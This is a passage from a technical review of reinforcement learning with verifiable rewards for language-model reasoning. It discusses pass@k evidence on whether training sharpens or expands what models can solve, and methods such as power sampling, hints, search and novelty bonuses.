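$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta \mid \text{accepted}] - \mathbb{E}[s_\theta \mid \text{rejected}]\,\Big\|.$$

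The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward, which is largest at a pass rate of 50%. Problems near that rate also waste the fewest rollouts, because the 16 rollouts in a group rarely all get the same reward. The chance that they do is 0.003% at a pass rate of 50%, but 85% at 1%.

Measuring every pass rate in advance would take too many rollouts, so Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a second, smaller language model to predict the standard deviation from the text of the problem. It learns from the results of recent groups and can make predictions for problems that the main model has never tried. The method usually selects the problem with the highest prediction from a random set of candidates.

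The tests used five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and more than 3 million mathematics problems. After the same number of training steps, accuracy was 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The models also needed 28% to 64% fewer steps to match GRPO's final accuracy. Both methods ran on eight GPUs, including the one that the new method reserved for its predictor. But an earlier method that also selects problems by predicted difficulty did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models, so choosing problems of medium difficulty doesn't guarantee an improvement.

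One reason is the second factor in the formula, which measures how much accepted and rejected outputs differ in the direction they push the parameters. When an untrained model starts far from the end in the two-chain task, it learns almost nothing, even though its pass rate of about 50% looks ideal. Its successes are lucky guesses that differ little from its failures, so the second factor is close to zero.

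Selection also can't help if the collection has no problems of the right difficulty. Yang's ANCORA system therefore has the model write new problems as well as solve them. The model receives a reward for a new problem if exactly one of its attempted solutions passes the verifier, which favours problems that are difficult but still solvable. Reinforcement learning from the base model failed because it had too few successes, so the model first needed a warm-up on its own verified outputs. The warm-up raised its success rate from 0.4% to 26.6%, and the full method then raised it to 81.5% on the benchmark that supplied the starting problems. Starting from the same problems, it reached 36.2% and 17.2% on two other benchmarks.

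Yang designed the system so that new problems could become starting points for harder ones, but in the reported run the model based its new problems on the original, human-selected set. The result comes from a single run of one model, and it doesn't show whether a model can build a long chain of increasingly difficult problems for itself.

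## What repeated sampling shows about trained models

In experiments with artificial tasks, researchers control what the model learned beforehand, so they can tell when reinforcement learning has added something. They lack that control with large general-purpose models, so they instead sample the base model and the trained model many times on the same questions and compare their pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation. If training improves single attempts but the base model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce. If the trained model solves questions that the base model fails with the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of questions the model can solve.

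### Why the curves can cross

On a benchmark of $N$ questions, pass@k is an average over questions with different pass rates, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) writes as

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and the base model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, so single-attempt accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%. If a question counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, however, the trained model can never score above 50%. The base model overtakes it at 18 attempts and scores 96% at 256.

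The curves can cross like this only if training lowered the pass rate on at least one question. If no pass rate had fallen, the trained model would be ahead at every $k$.

### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the best-known version of this test. For mathematics, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained by GRPO on two standard problem sets. They also tested two stronger mathematics models, two programming models and a vision model. Each base model got the same prompt as its trained counterpart, with no worked examples.

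The trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. One of the stronger mathematics models started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but eventually lost the lead.

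Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR sharpens the base model, making its existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Consistent with this, more questions had pass rates near 100% after training, but more also had a pass rate of zero. On the 2024 AIME, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Their perplexity analysis is weaker evidence. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers, and Yue and colleagues infer that the base model could already have written them. But an average over a long text can hide a single decisive step that the base model was very unlikely to produce. In a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2, changing one token's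 probability to one in a million would raise the perplexity only to about 1.22.

The pattern held under several changes in training. Yue and colleagues trained one model with six algorithms, and in each case its single-attempt accuracy was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model when both were given enough samples. These runs used only 2,000 training problems, however, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would do better.

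They also tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. They interpret this as a basic difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-R1 acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning, so some of the smaller model's gains may have come from RLVR on the larger one.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that RLVR changed the distribution of trained models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. Arithmetic is a narrow part of reasoning, so the result may not apply to other skills.

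### Questions gained and lost

An average can hide changes in which questions a model solves. In the revised version of *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with its base model question by question. A question counts as preserved if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the base model does. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, logic, programming and factual knowledge, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question in the main comparisons.

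| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained for an unusually long time, gained 48 and lost 175. In two further comparisons, a 1-billion-parameter language model and a vision model also lost more than they gained.

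Chance alone produces some gains and losses. If both models have a pass rate of one in 8,192 on a question and each makes 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it and a 23% chance that only the base model does. Because this noise adds about equally to gains and losses, it can't explain a split of 48 to 175, but it could easily explain one of 16 to 23. Some of the 48 gains may also be luck.

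The raw counts make the trained models look worse than they are, because the base models had already solved most of the questions, which left more for training to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2's base model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. After training, the model no longer solved 6.8% of those, but it solved 5.7% of the rest. In mathematics, it lost 4.4% of the solved questions and gained 6.6% of the unsolved ones, although that gain was only nine questions.

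Individual tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, show different patterns. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the base model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and the ProRL model in 96%, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. The trained model gained only two points from the extra attempts, so it probably kept giving the same wrong answers.

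The trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on three other tasks: arc_1d (completing one-dimensional patterns), boxnet (planning how to move boxes) and graph_color_vertex20 (colouring graphs with 20 vertices). These results are the study's clearest signs that the trained model can solve more problems in practice, because a model that only repeated the base model's solutions more often would eventually lose its lead.

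Losses probably occur mostly on questions that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for repeated sampling to find a solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts this for questions with pass rates between about 0.2% and 10%. At a pass rate of 1%, for example, 256 attempts find a solution 92% of the time, but only 15% of training groups with 16 rollouts contain one. The rest of the updates come mainly from other questions and may lower this pass rate further.

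Supervised fine-tuning did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one by imitating worked solutions and one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per question, the supervised model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four.

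| Minerva accuracy | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | not given here | 63.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.1% |

So the base model could have learned to solve more of these questions than it did under DAPO. But the comparison isn't equal, because the supervised model received solutions that DAPO would have had to find by sampling.

### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

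Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) summarise their position in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training, although they acknowledged that pass@k could fall. They suspected that earlier studies had trained on a single domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. A base model that has already seen a lot of mathematics has little left to discover there, but it may have much more to learn about an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

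ProRL is designed to keep a model improving over a long training run. It uses GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits and skips prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward. It also has a KL penalty, but periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy. The penalty then measures distance from that copy, so the policy can drift much further from the original base model.

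Wu and colleagues' counts support part of the argument. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, as were the three puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead. But the model also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. The long training run seems to have expanded what the model can solve on particular tasks while reducing it elsewhere.

The divide between familiar and unfamiliar domains isn't consistent either. *INFUSER* (2026), which tests a self-improvement method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, found the reverse. Its trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 128 attempts on four mathematics benchmarks, but the base model caught up after four attempts on a general-reasoning benchmark.

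Losses on some problems can also hide gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the base model initially failed to solve. Standard RLVR made some of them solvable, both in mathematics similar to the training data and on a separate benchmark. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while restricting them to easier problems could lower it. The model can learn from a problem with no successes only after a later rollout succeeds, so the benefit must come from problems that it could solve, but only rarely.

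*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the conflicting studies. It argues that training stays close to the base model's existing features and mainly improves performance on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend the range of problems the model can solve, but the model forgets how to solve some easier ones. Pass@k rises on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little, but in heavily trained domains the forgetting outweighs the gains.

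More training doesn't reliably help by itself. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with DAPO and compared it with the starting model on a benchmark of olympiad problems. The number of questions it gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number it lost rose from 22 to 61. This shows that a model can lose solutions steadily if nothing in the recipe prevents it. It doesn't refute the case for long training, because the run was much shorter than ProRL's and used a different recipe.

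### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer for the wrong reasons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses would include it 94% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends between 2 and 32 attempts. That limits success by guessing, but so few attempts will rarely find a solution that appears once in a thousand.

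Wen and colleagues also sampled many attempts but used a stricter measure of success, CoT-Pass@K. It requires at least one sample in which both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

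On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues also found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

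A simple theorem explains why rewarding only answers can favour good reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\quad\text{for correct reasoning,}\qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\quad\text{for faulty reasoning,}$$

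where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training favours correct reasoning on average. Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p_c = 0.1$. Correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about 1.4 and faulty reasoning about −0.16. Still, two-thirds of the accepted rollouts contain faulty reasoning, and each of them gets the same positive advantage as a sound solution. The theorem also concerns rollouts the model already produces, so it doesn't show that training creates new kinds of reasoning.

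The main weakness of the experiment is its judge, a small model that can accept a subtle mistake. One false acceptance in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a question as solved. The judge could also reject a base model's terse but valid solution as incomplete. Wen and colleagues reduced these risks by comparing three rules, which required one, most or all of the repeated checks to accept a solution.

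Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand, and their results suggest that guessing explains only part of the base models' success. They read the accepted solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of the six they could judge. These samples are small, but base models also overtake trained models as attempts increase on tasks where guessing is nearly impossible. This happened on programming problems with many test cases. It also happened in theorem proving, where Lean checked every proof and the prover that He and colleagues trained fell behind its starting model at hundreds of attempts.

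### Ring-Zero at a trillion parameters

Most of these comparisons use models with at most 32 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This model learned faster and scored higher than a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way. After 3,600 steps, the larger model solved 89.1% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 71.7% for the smaller one after 5,200 steps.

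Tang and colleagues also found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They conclude that the model first finds solutions it hadn't shown before (discovery) and then learns to produce them reliably (sharpening). On this account, each side of the debate is right about a different stage of training.

The early rise in pass@1024 counts against the view that RLVR can only sharpen, at least if reach means what a model solves in 1,024 attempts. But the rise has several possible causes. The reward also required a set format, so the model could have solved more problems because it had learned to finish its answers properly. Tang and colleagues also raised the length limit in stages from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, so the model could have solved more because it had room for longer answers. The levelling off is ambiguous too, since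 pass@1024 can't keep rising on a benchmark with few unsolved problems left.

Tang and colleagues describe the discovered abilities as "dormant" in the base model and call the knowledge from pretraining a rigid upper bound that reinforcement learning can't exceed. Their curve shows where one training run stopped gaining, which doesn't establish such a bound. The controlled experiments on combining skills suggest that a different sequence of problems might have produced further gains.

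### Similar gains without reinforcement learning

If RLVR mainly sharpens the base model's distribution, one should be able to get similar results by sharpening it directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each complete text to a power and sampling from the result:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no verifier or training.

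Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Suppose planning always leads to the same text, while guessing leads to one of three texts with equal probability. The planned text is then the most likely, at 40%, compared with 20% for each guessed text. With $\alpha = 4$, power sampling produces the planned text 84% of the time. The corresponding low temperature produces it only 16% of the time, because it sharpens the first choice without accounting for what follows.

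Sampling directly from the power distribution is infeasible because it would require adding up the weights of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. After the model writes a block of 192 tokens, the algorithm picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite the text from there, and compares the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. It repeats these steps ten times before moving to the next block. On average, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

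The table shows single-attempt accuracy, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. The GRPO version was trained on mathematics, so the programming and science tests are outside its training domain.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
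| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low-temperature sampling alone achieved two-thirds of GRPO's gain in mathematics, and power sampling achieved 87% of it. Power sampling also kept the base model's ability to benefit from many attempts, which GRPO partly lost. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), improves the method by restarting from points where the model is most uncertain about the next token.

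These results are strong evidence that much of the usual improvement in single-attempt accuracy doesn't require new solutions, but they don't rule out other effects of RLVR. Power sampling works when likely texts tend to be correct, and it would normally make a one-in-a-million proof even rarer. A verifier can reward that proof however unlikely it is, as long as the model samples it.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced training with random changes to a model's weights. They made up to 5,000 slightly altered copies of the model, scored each on a small set of problems, and kept the best 50. They then combined those copies' answers to each new question by vote. Across models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same training compute. It failed on models without pretraining. Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models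 are surrounded in weight space by versions that specialise in different tasks.

The comparison favours the random method, because 50 copies voted while the PPO and GRPO models usually gave a single answer. Some of the gain was also superficial. In a test on GSM8K, the method reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from answers the original model had got right but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions it had answered incorrectly.

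*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) later found a simpler explanation for much of the effect. The experiments left the weights unchanged and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as altering the weights. For strong models, a majority vote among ordinary samples was often enough. On Countdown, a number puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.6% with a single answer, 91.7% with randomly altered weights and 92.1% with ordinary voting. For weaker models, choosing the best copies still mattered.

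Random changes also vary in how well they carry over to new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 changes to each of 18 models and kept each model's 20 best on one set of GSM8K problems. On average, only a fifth of those 20 still improved performance on a second set, and for six models none did.

Voting returns the most common answer, so it can turn a 40% success rate into near-certainty if the wrong answers are scattered. Unlike RLVR, it can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. The experiments by Karan and Du, Gan and Isola, and Dufour and colleagues therefore mainly explain gains on problems the base model already solves fairly often. They provide little evidence about the questions that became solvable with ProRL after the base model had failed them thousands of times.

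### How sampling settings affect the result

Top-p sampling can make a correct solution impossible to sample. Yue and colleagues used it with a cutoff of 95% and a temperature of 0.6. Suppose the correct solution begins with a token that has a probability of 1%, and a single wrong token has the other 99%. The temperature reduces the 1% to about 0.05%, and the cutoff then removes the token.

Training can push a token below this cutoff, so a solution that has only become less common can look lost. Yue and colleagues partly checked for this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the gap. A fuller test would compare both models at several temperatures without a cutoff.

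The conclusion also depends on the base model. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues' counts therefore measure what ProRL added to a model that already had considerable reasoning ability, not what reinforcement learning would add to a model fresh from pretraining.

### When a rare answer becomes routine

Even pure sharpening can be useful. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and each attempt uses 10,000 tokens, a correct solution takes 10 million tokens on average. At a pass rate of 90%, it takes about 11,000. The user of the first model also needs a reliable way to pick out the correct answer, which may not exist outside mathematics and programming.

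Sharpening on single steps can also look like a new ability on a longer task. Suppose a task has five independent steps, and training raises the success rate on each from one in a thousand to 90%. A pass@k comparison on the individual steps would show only sharpening, because the base model can solve each of them within a few thousand attempts. The same comparison on the complete task would show a new ability, because the success rate rises from one in $10^{15}$ to 59%.

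In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written down the solutions, and lucky guessing can't explain a correct proof, so whole systems can do more than repeat answers from their training data.

These successes don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Such a system may combine a larger pretrained model, supervised training, reinforcement learning, long reasoning, computer tools and many parallel attempts, often with people choosing the problems and checking drafts, and any of these could have made the difference. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the same model from just before reinforcement learning on the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts. They would also need to test a copy given a comparable amount of supervised training instead, because the earlier model might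 fail only because it had never learned to use the tools or sustain a long argument.

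## Changes to the loop that widen exploration

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics training set. The model solved fewer than half of them even once. Under ordinary RLVR, it would learn nothing directly from the unsolved problems. Developers have tried to help models solve such problems by changing how the model generates its rollouts, what the verifier rewards, or how the update uses those rewards. Some of these changes can produce a first success on a problem, while others only make better use of existing successes.

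### Partial solutions as hints

In privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), Qu and colleagues take a human-written solution to a hard problem, cut it at several evenly spaced points, and find the shortest opening from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. They add this opening to the prompt and tell the model to continue from it. Half of the hard training prompts include such an opening, and the other half contain only the problem.

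Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts on its own and in 5% of attempts when the prompt includes the opening. The opening then raises the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains a success from 0.0016% to 56%. The model still writes everything that is rewarded, so the rollouts are on-policy for the longer prompt.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on 256 problems, each of which the model had failed 128 times. The table gives success rates in percent on these problems and on HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition.

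| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| GRPO on hard problems, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| GRPO on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| GRPO on hard and 1,000 easy problems, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
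| Imitation of hints plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 |

The model trained on these same hard problems, so its gains on them partly reflect practice. The improvement on HMMT is better evidence of general progress. When Qu and colleagues retested the untrained model, it solved 7.4% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, which helps explain why GRPO got so far without hints.

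Adding 1,000 easy problems without hints cut single-attempt success on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding smaller graphs to their training data helped, but their small graphs needed the same skill as the large ones. To test whether the shared skill matters, Qu and colleagues trained on two problems at a time. Compared with training on the hard problem alone, adding a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while adding an unrelated one made it much slower.

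### Worked examples in the prompt

Hints of this kind require a solution to the problem the model is trying to solve. Solved examples from the same kind of task are easier to get. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts two of them before some training prompts. The probability of including them starts at 50% and falls steadily to zero by the end of training.

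The largest relative gain came in Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to write valid Q but solved only 5.0% of the test problems. When training included worked examples, the model solved 26.3%. Both versions also got partial credit for passing some of a problem's tests.

The examples can help by producing early successes. On a word-sorting task, they raised the success rate of an untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1.3% to 8.7%. If every problem had the average pass rate, the share of 16-rollout groups with at least one success would rise from 19% to 77%. After training, the model scored 76% with the method and 53% without it.

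But early successes can't explain every gain. On one-dimensional pattern puzzles, the examples lowered the untrained model's success rate from 4.7% to 2.0%, yet training with them still led to a higher final success rate, 31% compared with 26% without them. The benefit also depended on the algorithm. When Agashe and colleagues replaced GRPO with RLOO, the examples helped greatly on three tasks but lowered accuracy on the pattern puzzles from 10.3% to 8.0%, and on matrix manipulation from 8.7% to 1.7%.

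### Taking the help away

Training with a hint $h$ raises $\pi(y \mid x, h)$, the probability of a solution given both the problem and the hint. Users will supply only the problem, so training must also raise $\pi(y \mid x)$, which it can do only through the shared parameters. If training with the hint lifts the unaided pass rate from one in a million to 1%, about 15% of groups without the hint will contain a success, and training can continue without it. If the rate rises only to one in 100,000, about one group in 6,250 will contain a success, and progress will nearly stop once the hint is removed.

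Qu and colleagues think that training with hints helps a model solve problems without them because reasoning models revisit earlier steps. A model that restates the opening given in the hint and rebuilds part of it practises from positions it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. It then solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

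A developer could instead use the hint to find a solution and then train the model to write that solution without it. This makes the sample off-policy. If the hinted model can produce every valid output, the exact correction is

$$\nabla_\theta p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, h)}\, R(x,y)\, s_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

If the pass rate is one in a million unaided and 5% with the hint, the ratio averages 0.00002 over the accepted outputs, so the average update is exactly as small as it was without the hint. The hint removes most of the wait for a success, but the probability of a rare output still grows slowly, as it does even under the exact gradient.

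Leaving out the ratio turns the update into imitation, which can raise a rare solution's probability much faster but can also damage the rest of the model's behaviour. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, imitating hints together with the model's own successful endings gave worse results on the hard problems than GRPO with no help.

Agashe and colleagues gradually reduce the share of prompts that include examples. In their runs, performance didn't collapse as the examples became rarer. On the pattern puzzles, starting with examples in half of the prompts worked better than starting with many more or many fewer. The model practises without examples throughout training, but this schedule can't guarantee that its unaided pass rate will rise enough before the examples run out.

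### Demonstrations and search

A demonstration from outside the loop supplies a valid output even if the model would never sample one. The results depend on whose solutions the model imitates. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Imitating short human solutions lowered the Qwen3 model's HMMT score from 29.1% to 24.5%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in style, because human solutions leave out most of the trial and error that these models rely on.

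Search can find better outputs without a teacher. AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, simulates hundreds of continuations before each move. At each position in the search it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries across all moves from the position. A rarely tried move gradually gains priority as $N$ grows, which never happens in plain sampling. As in expert iteration, the network then learns from the search, here by training to predict how often the search chose each move.

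The search still depends on the network. If $P(a)$ is one in a million and $c$ is about 1.25, the second term is only 0.00004 after 800 simulations, and the search will probably ignore the move. During training, AlphaZero therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities at the current position.

Removing the search after training makes the program much weaker. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program that played only Go, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055. With a gap that large, the network alone would almost never beat the version with search.

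Search is harder to apply to text because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and nobody has a reliable way to score a half-finished argument. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1 but could not make the model improve steadily with it. Search suits formal proofs better because Lean reports exactly what remains to be proved after each step. AlphaProof, which combined this kind of search with Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

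Sampling from a broader distribution is a change that takes much less compute. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) found that the final layers of recent reasoning models put nearly all the probability on one next token, while intermediate layers still spread it over several. Its method, Latent Exploration Decoding, adds in the predictions of some intermediate layers when the final layer's prediction is uncertain. Using it to generate GRPO rollouts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy under ordinary decoding from 42.0% to 43.1%. The method chooses only among tokens the final layer already ranks highly, so it can't reach a solution that starts with a low-ranked token.

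### Bonuses for new answers

The verifier can also reward novelty, which gives the update a signal even when every answer is wrong. A classic reinforcement learning method counts how often the learner has tried each action and adds a bonus for the less common ones. Counting whole texts would be useless, because almost every long text is new. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) counts final answers instead. This is practical because its base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even after many samples.

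If $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}.$$

In the version that worked best, Song and colleagues subtract a constant from the bonus, multiply the result by a small coefficient, and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Suppose the constant is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.2, as in one of their experiments, and that all the answers so far are wrong.

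| Answer | Times given | Bonus | After subtracting 0.5 | Added to the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.08 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

GRPO alone would leave the model unchanged. With the bonus, the update makes the reasoning that led to 12 less likely and the reasoning that led to 7 more likely. Both changes are small compared with the update for a single success in a group of eight, which would get an advantage of 2.6. Song and colleagues exclude the answer's tokens from the update so that the model can't get the bonus just by writing a different number at the end.

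Without subtracting the constant, the bonus helped the models solve more of the training questions but gave no consistent improvement on the tests. Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus kept rewarding visits to answers the verifier had already rejected. With the constant subtracted, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 40.3% to 41.9% on single attempts and from 62.7% to 64.2% with 32 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 21.8% to 24.3% on single attempts but fell from 47.4% to 44.8% with 32. These figures use each method's best checkpoint.

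A model could give the same new answer in all eight rollouts, so rewarding answers that haven't appeared before doesn't guarantee variety within a batch. A second method therefore penalises repeated answers within a group. Training with it solved fewer training questions than the count bonus did, but the final model usually gave more varied answers. By the end of training, the Llama model scored 41.0% with 32 attempts, compared with 36.2% under GRPO.

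Song and colleagues also proved why such bonuses need shared parameters. Suppose a question has a million possible lines of reasoning and only one leads to the right answer. If the learner learns nothing about the other lines from trying one, any algorithm needs on the order of a million attempts in the worst case. If seeing an answer once lets the learner avoid every line that leads to it, the search takes at most one attempt per answer. If it can rule out only 90% of the lines this way, the bound is about 100,000 attempts.

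The hardest test used 996 questions that the Llama model had failed 512 times each. With either bonus, the model solved more questions during training than with GRPO, but none of the methods meaningfully improved the test results. On an AIME problem, a model that keeps trying new numbers can eventually hit the right one by luck, and the update will then reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. For a theorem, the method has no distinct answers to count, because every proof ends in the same statement.

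### Bonuses based on internal representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty inside the model. They average the model's last-layer activations over an output to get a vector $h$, and give output $i$ in a group of $G$ a bonus of

$$h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i,$$

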